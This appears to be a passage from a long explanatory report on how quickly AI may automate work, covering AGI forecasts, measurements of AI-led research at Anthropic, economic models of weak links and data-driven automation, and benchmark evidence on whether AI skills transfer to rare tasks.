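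All three returned to their forecasts in comments from about early 2025. Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median year for AGI. Progress on important tests had been faster than he expected, but big new models had come out more slowly. Cotra's forecast had become much shorter, mainly because AI had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks lasting a few hours. She said her new forecast was close to that of another commenter, who was about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's on a multiplicative scale. That implies a date around the end of 2030.

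Cotra had also expected an assistant that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping to arrive before AI could handle programming tasks of an hour or more, but the programming came first. This fits her picture of AI as a specialist, and it is some evidence that AI does not automatically become able to do everyday work once it can do technical work. Kokotajlo was less troubled by this because he had forecast in 2021 that AI assistants would not become really useful until the start of 2026, a year or two before he expected superintelligence.

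Erdil moved his median for the full automation of remote work from 40 years to 30, and by April 2025 he was at about 20. AI revenue was growing faster and AI systems had become more useful than he had expected, and progress in reasoning had sped up. His median scenario had included AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and it took less than two. But he thought progress in keeping a long piece of work coherent had only stayed on trend, so he did not halve his forecast.

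In the 2023 dialogue he had also agreed that his forecast would move closer to Cotra's if a system trained on other kinds of video game became decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, comes close to this, though those games are much simpler.

In a later comment, Kokotajlo judged that the world had reached roughly the fourth stage of his scenario, a few months behind its dates. His median forecast had been about a year slower than the scenario.

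### How much AI research AI does now

By August 2026, Anthropic had not reached the fifth stage, in which AI does basically all the research at its company. It had begun to measure its progress towards that stage, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the method. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company's model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

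*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it entirely without people.

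These figures support both sides. AI came into use for almost every kind of research task within a short time, rather than taking over the most common ones one by one. This fits the view that general ability matters more than separate projects. But every kind of task still needed a person somewhere. The survey is also poorly suited to finding rare tasks. A kind of task that comes up once in 100,000 has an 86 per cent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 15,000, and if it did appear, it would be grouped with more common ones. Finally, a Claude model judged how much of the work Claude does, so its judgments may be biased.

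The share is far higher for code alone. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the filing the company first made in October for its stock-market listing. The Chinese financial site 金融界 adds in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

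Research sped up by much less than 45 times. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence they had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

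Part of the gap between 45 and 2 exists because lines of code are a poor measure of work. Another part comes from the work people still have to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how checking Claude's code became the slow step at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. This is an example of Amdahl's law, although reviewing code is a common task rather than a rare one.

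Nobody knows how much faster the people and AI systems at a company have to work for progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that they would have to work about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or work about 40 times as fast if that gain was fourfold. If Anthropic is right, limits such as computing power already cancel out most of the benefit of faster labour, and automating the last research tasks would do less to speed up the automation of everything else.

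*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the doubling may not apply to messier work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts this pace several months ahead of AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. It adds that, by simple extrapolation, AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. For that to happen, the share of research that AI does entirely alone would have to go from nothing to everything, but the figures so far show a rapid rise only in work that people still supervise.

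### From automatable to automated

Kokotajlo once predicted that AI research would be automated about one day after it became 99 per cent automatable. Another participant in the discussion called this wildly optimistic and argued that employment law alone would delay most businesses by six months. The critic expected the usual gap between automatable and automated to be about ten years, give or take five, because the people facing replacement would resist.

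The critic's example was real estate conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a property from seller to buyer. The transfer only changes an entry in a land register and the balances of some bank accounts. Before that, somebody has to confirm the identities of the buyer and seller and check the documents for problems they should know about. The critic thought existing AI could do more than 99 per cent of this work, and asked whether any conveyancing solicitors had replaced all their staff.

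The 99 per cent figure was the critic's impression, not a measurement. Even if it is right, the example doesn't explain why firms still employ the staff. Firms may be slow to change, or clients may want a solicitor who is liable for mistakes. But the remaining 1 per cent, such as a disputed boundary or a forgotten right of way, may also be why clients hire a solicitor at all, just as a car that needs help on one trip in 100 must carry a driver on every trip. In that case conveyancing can't yet be fully automated, and it is an example of the long tail rather than of slow adoption.

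One reply to the critic was that Kokotajlo had been talking only about AI research. Another was that AI companies would automate their research gradually, so the last step from 99 per cent would be small. Anthropic's figures fit the second reply, since staff there were already handing over work while AI could do none of it entirely alone. An AI company also owns the model, employs the people who know best how to use it, and has rivals who are also automating their research. A firm of solicitors has fewer reasons to hurry. If it kept its conveyancing staff for ten years after AI could do all their work, Kokotajlo's 2023 forecast could still be right, because it was about when AI could do the jobs.

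## The case that the last tasks stay human and grow in value

Dario Amodei was being optimistic when he said that everyone would do the last 10 per cent of a job once AI had automated the other 90. The remaining tasks could expand to fill the working day, so people would keep their jobs and get far more done. Economists made the same case about earlier machines. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's 2015 argument that when machines make some steps of a process cheaper or more reliable, the steps people still do become more valuable.

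Gans replied to Amodei that firms might instead need fewer lawyers. The outcome depends largely on how much the remaining tasks benefit from extra time and how much client demand for the service grows.

### A lawyer's week

Suppose a law firm has ten lawyers who each work 40 hours a week, and a typical case takes one of them ten hours. The lawyer spends nine of those hours reading documents, researching and drafting, and one working out a strategy with the client. The firm finishes 40 cases a week. AI then takes over the nine hours of routine work at almost no cost.

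If clients still bring 40 cases a week and each case still gets an hour of strategy, the firm has 40 hours of work left and needs one lawyer. If lower fees bring in 120 cases, it needs three. All ten lawyers keep their jobs only if the firm gets 400 cases a week, ten times as many as before.

The lawyers could instead spend longer on each case. At four hours of strategy per case, ten lawyers can handle 100 cases a week, so the firm needs only two and a half times as many cases to keep everyone. But clients will pay for the extra hours only if better strategy is worth it to them.

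The same rule applies to both versions. If fees pay only for lawyers' time and the hourly rate stays the same, the number of lawyers depends on how much clients spend in total. A one-hour case costs a tenth as much as a ten-hour case, so clients have to buy ten times as many to spend the same amount. For the number of lawyers not to fall, the elasticity of demand has to be at least 1, which means that total spending doesn't fall when the price does.

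Real fees also cover offices, insurance and other overheads, which makes it harder for a firm to keep all its lawyers. If lawyers' time accounts for half the fee, a 90 per cent cut in that time lowers the fee by only 45 per cent, but the firm still needs ten times as many one-hour cases. Demand does sometimes grow a lot. Gans mentions bank tellers, whose work changed after cash machines spread while demand for banking expanded.

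Even if the remaining work becomes more valuable, fewer people may do it. Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk. Software takes over the routine bookkeeping, and the clerk still handles exceptions, problem-solving and conversations with clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. An employer can also split the remaining tasks among different workers. When AI reads the scans, a hospital might ask its radiologists both to advise other doctors and to monitor the AI, or it might hire a specialist for the monitoring.

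### When one poor step spoils the result

Extra time on strategy is most valuable when a bad strategy would waste all the other work on the case. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 *O-ring* model describes this kind of production. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, so one poor step spoils the whole product.

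Suppose a legal case has ten steps, a lawyer does each well enough 95 per cent of the time, and a single poor step loses the case. The chance that all ten go well is 0.95 to the power of 10, or 60 per cent. If AI does nine of the steps perfectly, the chance rises to 95 per cent. The lawyer's care over the remaining step also becomes more valuable, because improving it from 95 to 99 per cent now adds 4 percentage points to the chance of success, up from 2.5 when the lawyer did all ten steps.

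The lawyer also has more time for that step. Gans and Avi Goldfarb call this the *focus mechanism*. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several essential tasks, so when a machine takes over one, the others get more attention and their quality improves. For example, a manager who spends less time on scheduling can prepare better for a difficult negotiation.

All of this requires AI to do its share well. If it did each of the nine steps well enough only 90 per cent of the time, the chance of a good result would fall to 37 per cent, and the firm would do better without AI.

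O-ring production also increases the reward for automating the last step. A perfect machine for the tenth step would add 5 percentage points if AI already did the other nine perfectly, compared with about 3 if the lawyer still did them. Gans expects firms to adopt AI in packages because automating one task changes the return from automating another. He adds that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible option, because workers may contribute more just as the employer gains an alternative to them.

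Kausik expects workers to take on rarer tasks with the time that automation saves them, and gives an example of how automation could first help and then hurt them. A worker who can do 80 per cent of the tasks in a service meets nearly all the needs of about half the clients. Software then takes over the most common 30 per cent of tasks, which frees the worker to take on rarer ones. Together they do 90 per cent of the tasks and satisfy 80 per cent of the clients, and the worker's own contribution rises by about 56 per cent. A further round of automation lets them satisfy every client but adds less than 3 per cent to the worker's contribution, and any automation after that only takes work away from the worker.

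### Weak links and the ceiling on output

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar idea to the whole economy. A *weak link* is a task that limits total output because the other tasks can't replace it. With all tasks equally important, their model gives total output as

Y = (average of y<sub>i</sub><sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup> over all tasks)<sup>σ/(σ − 1)</sup>,

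where y<sub>i</sub> is the amount of task i that the economy does and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1. When σ is close to 0, output depends entirely on the scarcest task, just as extra steering wheels are useless to a factory that has run out of engines. Within a single task, however, people and machines can replace each other completely, and firms use whichever costs less.

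Under this formula, partial automation can raise output only up to a limit. Suppose people do every task at first, with one unit of labour in each, so output is 1. Then a share s of the tasks becomes free and unlimited.

1. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so a task available in unlimited amounts adds zero to the average. Only the remaining tasks, a share 1 − s, still count.
2. The workers move to those tasks, so each one now gets 1/(1 − s) units of labour.
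3. The average becomes (1 − s) × (1/(1 − s))<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>, which simplifies to (1 − s)<sup>1/σ</sup>.
4. Raising this to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives output of (1 − s)<sup>−1/(1 − σ)</sup>.

| Share of tasks that becomes free | Output when σ is near 0 | Output when σ = 0.3 | Output when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times |
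| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

The law firm example shows why the columns differ. If each case needs a fixed hour of strategy however much research is done, ten lawyers can handle at most ten times as many cases as before. If unlimited research can partly replace strategy, each case takes less of a lawyer's time and output can rise more than tenfold.

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ. Most studies of how easily machines in general replace labour give values between 0.3 and 0.7, but σ should be lower than that because those estimates also include the effect of firms automating more tasks. They also point out that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. Extra computing power became cheaper faster than businesses found uses for it, as we would expect if σ is low. But these figures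 cover the whole economy, and σ could be quite different within a single job, such as a lawyer's.

The formula also works when tasks have unequal weights, as long as s is the automated tasks' share of working time at the start. For the accounting clerk with 1,000 kinds of task, the 473 most common kinds fill 90 per cent of the time, so automating them makes s equal to 90 per cent. The remaining 527 kinds limit output no more than a single task filling a tenth of the clerk's day would. Their number affects how much it costs to automate them, and so how long people keep doing them.

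The gains depend heavily on whether workers can move to the remaining tasks. A lawyer can easily move from documents to strategy, but most lawyers could not quickly become electricians. Jones and Tonetti's own examples assume that workers stay where they are, which replaces the exponent with the smaller −σ/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.3, making 95 per cent of tasks free then multiplies output by 3.6, compared with 72 if everybody can move. With workers staying put, free and unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent, and free and unlimited AI for all cognitive work would raise it by less than a fifth.

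### What the ceiling means for growth

Growth eventually slows if people must always do some tasks. Once everything else is practically free, output can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up substantially only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

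We cannot tell from the ceiling when that will be. If people's share of the tasks shrinks by 1.7 per cent a year, the ceiling rises by about 2.4 per cent a year if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share shrank at that rate from 1950 to 2023, while labour productivity grew at 2.3 per cent a year. If AI halved people's share every year, the ceiling would rise 2.7-fold every year, and we would hardly notice the weak links. So the model allows both slow and explosive growth, depending on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

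To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks each industry has needed since 1950 and estimate how far each had been automated in each decade. Machines' share of tasks in American business rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023, while workers' share of income fell only from 65 to 58 per cent. Workers therefore earn nearly the same share of income from a share of tasks less than a third as large. If the estimates are right, this strongly supports the view that remaining tasks grow in value, but Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but this figure drops to 0.1 if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged.

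They then simulate two futures. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, annual growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than without the acceleration. In this case, whether the last 3 per cent of tasks ever become automatable makes no visible difference for about 75 years. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks have to stay human. An infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing a real economy, but the result shows that weak links don't prevent explosive growth if they all eventually disappear.

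These figures date from March 2026 and are preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post from July, gives growth in the fastest scenario as 13 per cent by 2040 but predicts at least 30 per cent, mainly on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to economists' belief that weak links are a serious constraint. But two people who agree on σ could still differ by decades on timing if they expect different rates of automation. If people's share of tasks fell by 4 per cent a year, roughly the rate for the computer industry, it would take about 70 years to drop from 19 per cent to 1 per cent. If AI halved the share every year, the same drop would take a little over four years.

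### Dearer tasks and new tasks

As the last tasks rise in value, firms have more reason to automate them. When 90 per cent of tasks become free and σ is near 0, output per worker rises tenfold, and so do wages, because no income goes to the owners of the free machines. In the earlier example, a system costs $20,000 to set up for each kind of task and covers 100 accounting clerks. A tenfold wage rise increases the number of kinds worth automating from 120 to all 1,000, assuming the set-up cost stays the same. If people build the system, their wages would rise too, which would raise the set-up cost and remove much of this effect.

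People who do the scarce tasks may also make them easier to automate. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect checking AI's work to become the main scarce task, because AI's output can grow much faster than the time people have to check it. But experts' corrections are also training data, so experts who check AI's work help to train their replacements. AI also takes over the junior work that would have taught future experts how to check. This suggests that checking could become more valuable but less secure as a job, though the argument is theoretical.

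New tasks can offset some of the work that people lose to automation. Gans describes the distinction that Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo draw between *displacement*, when machines take over people's tasks, and *reinstatement*, when innovation creates new tasks that people do better. If new tasks worth 1 per cent of all work appeared each year, people did them at first, and AI took over a tenth of people's tasks each year, people's share of the work would settle at around 10 per cent. If AI took over half of their tasks each year, the share would settle at around 2 per cent. New tasks could therefore prevent full automation indefinitely, but they would provide less work for people the faster AI learned them, and none if AI did them better from the start.

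Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out. They treat a satellite-guided tractor as a new way of tilling the soil, a task farmers have always had. They also point out that adding an essential task to an economy of weak links could lower output, because that task can also hold up the rest.

In *No Last Mile*, Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) include a steady supply of new work. In their model, AI systems become less reliable as workplaces, standards and customers change, so people have to keep checking them, handling exceptions and providing new data. They estimate that this would occupy 5 to 7 per cent of labour in the long run. The work never ends in the model because they assume that only people can do it. If AI could update itself, this result would no longer hold.

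### Which bottlenecks have to be automated

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines which tasks would stay human if AI could do everything. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if output can't keep growing unless there is more of that work or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. People also value *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or literature, but it could stay at today's level while the economy grows. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing.

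Under the assumptions of Restrepo's model, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. If only people did a bottleneck task, its price would keep rising as everything else became more plentiful, until automating it was worth the computing power. Some supplementary work may stay human for good, even though AI could do all of it, because the computing power is more useful elsewhere. The tasks that stay human are therefore ones whose value stops growing.

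Wages can't stay above the cost of the computing power that would do the same work. If AI could replace an engineer for $6 an hour, about what early testers of GPT-6 Astra paid for each agent, an engineer working at the same pace could not earn more than that for long. A skill can still earn a high wage while AI can't do one essential task that requires it. The wage drops at once if a better algorithm makes that last task automatable, but moves smoothly towards the cost of computing power if the algorithm already exists and computing power is the limit. Workers' share of total income would approach zero, but as a group they would still earn at least as much as before AI, provided that land, energy and other resources aren't scarce.

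In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025), workers can keep a fixed share of income however much computing power grows, provided AI can never do some essential physical tasks. Bara also gives an example where AI can do physical work but needs ten million times as much computing power as for cognitive work. If computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates depend heavily on the growth rate. If computing power kept tripling every year, AI would take over physical work after about 17 years.

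### Explosive growth with bottlenecks

Automating research could remove the remaining bottlenecks faster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help researchers in others. Automation sets off two feedback loops. Better technology speeds up further research, and higher output pays for more of it. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

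In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if task automation advances fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this with Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration, but the two models are compatible, since both allow explosive growth when weak links disappear quickly. Davidson and colleagues show that a few hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent very fast growth, but their simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, and they don't show that rare tasks will be automated fast enough.

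### Whether a laboratory can end human work

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone in an AI laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He made the argument in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul. He compares AI with electricity, which didn't change the economy much until people had turned scientific discoveries into useful products and adopted them. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will start to improve itself, but doesn't expect even that to replace workers overnight. He expects jobs to change radically, and advises people to build skills that complement AI.

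The argument is much stronger against sudden replacement than against gradual replacement. A law firm won't dismiss its staff on the day a lab announces a new model, but it could automate their last tasks over the following ten years. If AI takes over developing products and fitting them to each workplace, the delay between a discovery and its widespread use could become much shorter than it was for electricity.

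Narayanan also wants people to set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI, and warns of a stronger political backlash if they don't. Some tasks might then stay human because people decide they should. Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer humans if AI were good enough. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when the alternative was a tireless team of the world's best experts, or refuse a sick child better medical care because a machine provided it.

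## Whether skill at common tasks carries over to rare ones

The first two views differ mainly on *transfer*, which is improvement at one task from training or experience on another. Economists call it a spillover. Without transfer, an AI system would need examples of each rare task, and few exist.

### Why rare tasks are short of data

Much of the data that AI could learn from comes from people doing their jobs. In the 1/k job, a clerk who does 5,000 tasks a year does the most common kind about 670 times a year and the rarest about once every 18 months. After ten years, the office has about 6,700 examples of the most common kind and six or seven of the rarest. Firms could pool their records, but records of rare tasks are often poor. If the clerk recovers a double payment over the phone, the books may show only that the money came back.

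Some tasks also yield little useful data however often people do them. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, give two likely reasons: success may become clear only after many steps, or the result may be hard to check. AI companies fill such gaps by hiring lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce examples. Hiring experts makes sense for a task that thousands of firms share, but much less sense for reconstructing one firm's flood-damaged receipts.

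Even fairly weak transfer could make up for most of the shortage. In the 1/k job, the most common task leaves 1,000 records for every record of the rarest. Suppose a record of any other task is worth 1 per cent as much as a record of the task itself. All the other tasks together leave nearly 7,500 records for every one of the rarest, which adds the equivalent of about 75 records. The gap in useful data between the most common task and the rarest then shrinks from 1,000-fold to 14-fold. If other records are worth 10 per cent as much, it shrinks to about twofold. Real transfer is less even, since practice at matching invoices probably helps a lot with double payments and hardly at all with court-ordered deductions.

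### A model in which work produces data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia, who are economists at MIT, built a model of how fast automation can go when it depends on such data. The basic version has three main assumptions:

1. Each task yields data whenever a person or an AI system does it.
2. Data makes AI more productive, with diminishing returns. AI's productivity at a task is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power η, a number between 0 and 1. If η is 0.2, doubling the data raises productivity by 15 per cent. If η is 0.5, it raises it by 41 per cent.
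3. Whichever of AI and human labour is cheaper does the task.

The basic version also has no transfer, and the amounts of labour and capital never change. Capital here includes the computers that run AI.

If tasks can't easily replace one another, as in the weak-link models, AI eventually does almost all of them. But people's share of the tasks ends up shrinking only in proportion to t<sup>−η/(1−η)</sup>, where t is the time elapsed. The exponent is easiest to derive when all tasks are alike:

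1. AI does work, and so adds data, at a rate proportional to data<sup>η</sup>. The amount of data therefore grows in proportion to t<sup>1/(1−η)</sup>.
2. AI's productivity is proportional to data<sup>η</sup>, so it grows in proportion to t<sup>η/(1−η)</sup>.
3. As AI produces more of each automated task, the economy also needs more of each remaining one. A fixed number of workers can keep up only by concentrating on fewer tasks, so their share falls as fast as AI's productivity rises.

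| η | People's share shrinks in proportion to | Time needed to halve the share | Time needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | t<sup>−1/4</sup> | 16 times the time elapsed | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | t<sup>−1</sup> | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | t<sup>−4</sup> | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |

If people's share is 10 per cent after ten years, then with η at 0.2 it reaches 5 per cent after 160 years and 1 per cent after 100,000. With η at 0.5, it reaches those levels after 20 and 100 years. Farboodi and colleagues use 0.2 in their graphs but did not estimate it. They chose the form of the second assumption because a language model's errors fall as a power of the amount of training data, and they call the step from errors to economic productivity a "substantial" assumption. The model therefore shows that the last tasks could take extremely long to automate, but it can't be used to predict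 whether they will.

AI begins with a large stock of inherited data, such as the text of the internet, and at first new data adds little to it. During this phase, the share of automated tasks rises in nearly a straight line. Extending that line to full automation gives a date that is too early. With η at 0.2, people would still be doing two thirds of their original share of tasks on that date. In one of the economists' simulations, automation is fast until AI does about 95 per cent of tasks, then slows noticeably.

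In the model, AI could do the last tasks, but people keep them because human labor is cheaper and the computing power is worth more elsewhere. If a clerk keeps a task because AI gets it wrong, though, cheaper computing power wouldn't fix those errors.

The slow finish also has little to do with rare tasks. In the simulation just mentioned, every task starts with the same amount of data, and tasks differ by at most 5 per cent in how well AI can use it. Diminishing returns and a fixed amount of capital are enough to slow the last stage of automation, even when no task is rarer than another. The model therefore supports the long-tail argument less than its conclusion suggests.

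### Adding transfer and capital

When Farboodi and colleagues add transfer between tasks to their model, AI eventually does almost every task, provided that data from each task can carry over to every other, directly or through a chain of related tasks. This holds even when tasks easily replace one another, a case where automation might otherwise stop partway. Weak-link tasks become fully automated even without transfer, so transfer mainly affects how fast that happens. In the simulations, stronger transfer gives automation a one-time boost but doesn't change its long-run pace.

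A one-time boost can still bring the dates forward a lot. If all tasks are alike and transfer makes the data ten times as useful, the economy reaches any given human share in about a tenth of the time, so the 100,000 years in the example above become 10,000. Halving the human share would still take 16 times the time elapsed, so the last stretch of automation would come sooner but still be slow.

Transfer may also be uneven. Farboodi and colleagues describe a "core" of data-rich work, such as software, and a "periphery" to which little of what AI learns in the core transfers. AI automates only the core at first. They add that faster learning from the core's own data can delay automation of the periphery, because it draws computing power to the core that the periphery could have used. By their formula, however, this happens only when the two kinds of work easily replace each other. If they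 are poor substitutes, or "weak links", a more productive core makes peripheral work more valuable and brings its automation forward.

Allowing capital to grow changes the result far more. Farboodi and colleagues say that a fixed amount of capital might describe a period when supply chains prevent computing power from growing quickly. If people can instead save and invest, higher output pays for more computers, which do more work and produce more data. The model then reaches full automation by a finite date, even without transfer and with steeply diminishing returns. Output becomes infinite on the same date, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario.

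When all tasks are alike, tripling the capital cuts people's share to about a third of what it was, or less. If AI's computing power kept tripling every year, people's share would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent in just over two years. That pace may not last, and more computing power doesn't help with tasks that AI can't do at all. But anyone who cites the model as evidence of a long delay has to explain why computing power would stop growing.

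The model also assumes that data never goes out of date, but Ansari and colleagues expect it to lose value as work changes. This is a serious problem for rare tasks, because the rules may change before a firm has collected more than a few examples.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Experiments can show whether AI needs many examples to learn a new task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use what worked on one level in the next. The games avoid language and cultural knowledge, so a model can't rely on what it has read. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026.

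AI closed this gap within six months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9 per cent. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent by December (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

The result is strong evidence that AI can learn some new tasks from very little experience, and so that a shortage of examples need not prevent automation. The score also depended heavily on memory. GPT-6 Astra scored only 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, compared with 99.9 per cent when software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

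ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, warns against reading too much into the score. It writes that the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". ARC Prize had been more confident in its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which says the test makes the same demands as real tasks. GPT-6 Astra's other scores support this caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, another professional test.

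Causes are probably easier to identify in games than in rare job tasks. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 and compared them with AI systems. On average, people recognised a game's mechanism about 91 actions after first triggering it, and AI systems took about 24. But many of the mechanisms had immediately visible effects close by. A clerk might pay a supplier twice because the supplier changed its name four months earlier, and nothing on the screen would connect the name change to the double payment.

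In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested learning when the rules were harder to guess. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. The best human player in each game, out of 21 to 30 students, had an average peak score of 84.3. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 80.1 and GPT-6 Astra 76.2, both above the top five students' average of 75.1.

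Li and colleagues measured how fast scores rose over ten attempts when the same game was repeated and when its characters or layout changed but its rule stayed the same. This comparison is the part of their study most relevant to rare tasks.

| Model and the software running it | Rise per attempt, same game | Rise per attempt, changed game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
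| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Claude Opus 5 kept most of its rate of learning when a game's surface changed, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost more than half. The weaker systems sometimes chose the menu position that had worked before, even though the menu had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about half its rate in one program and none in another, so the loss depends partly on something other than the model. The figures come from three trials per game, so small differences may be due to chance. They also cover only changes within a single game, whereas a clerk's rare tasks can also differ in their rules.

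### Transfer between kinds of work

Training a model on one kind of work can make it better at another. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained an open model on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and scheduling, none of which involved software engineering. The model's success rate rose from 10 to 27.5 per cent on new office tasks, and from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software.

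The model seems to have learned better working habits. It ran formal tests on its code in 73 per cent of attempts, up from 38 per cent, and added about a quarter as many lines as before. Another task was to calculate the share of homepage clicks that led to shop visits. The untrained model divided the numbers the wrong way round, noticed that the rates were above 100 per cent, and carried on. The trained model got it right. Checking whether an answer makes sense is useful in almost any rare task.

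This was one training run of one model, and Ritchie and colleagues did not test how much the same amount of software training would have helped. They also began by training the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, so some of the gain may come from copying a better model. If points on the two tests are comparable at all, a third of the gain carried over, so training on the task itself could still help a lot.

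Studies from 2025 found that transfer depends heavily on the subject. *Breaking Barriers* found that models trained on mathematics or code improved at both, but scored 0.27 per cent lower on average in knowledge-intensive subjects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse, which contradicts part of the first result. These studies used much weaker models than today's, so they are better evidence that transfer can fail than of how often it fails now.

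*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that performance in mathematics, code and science gained most from training on other subjects. All three were common in the models' earlier training data, and the new training helped the models use that knowledge. Logic, simulation and work with tables were less common in the earlier data, and performance on them improved mainly when the new training included them. If rare tasks follow the same pattern, transfer will help least where data is scarcest, which could slow the automation of those tasks.

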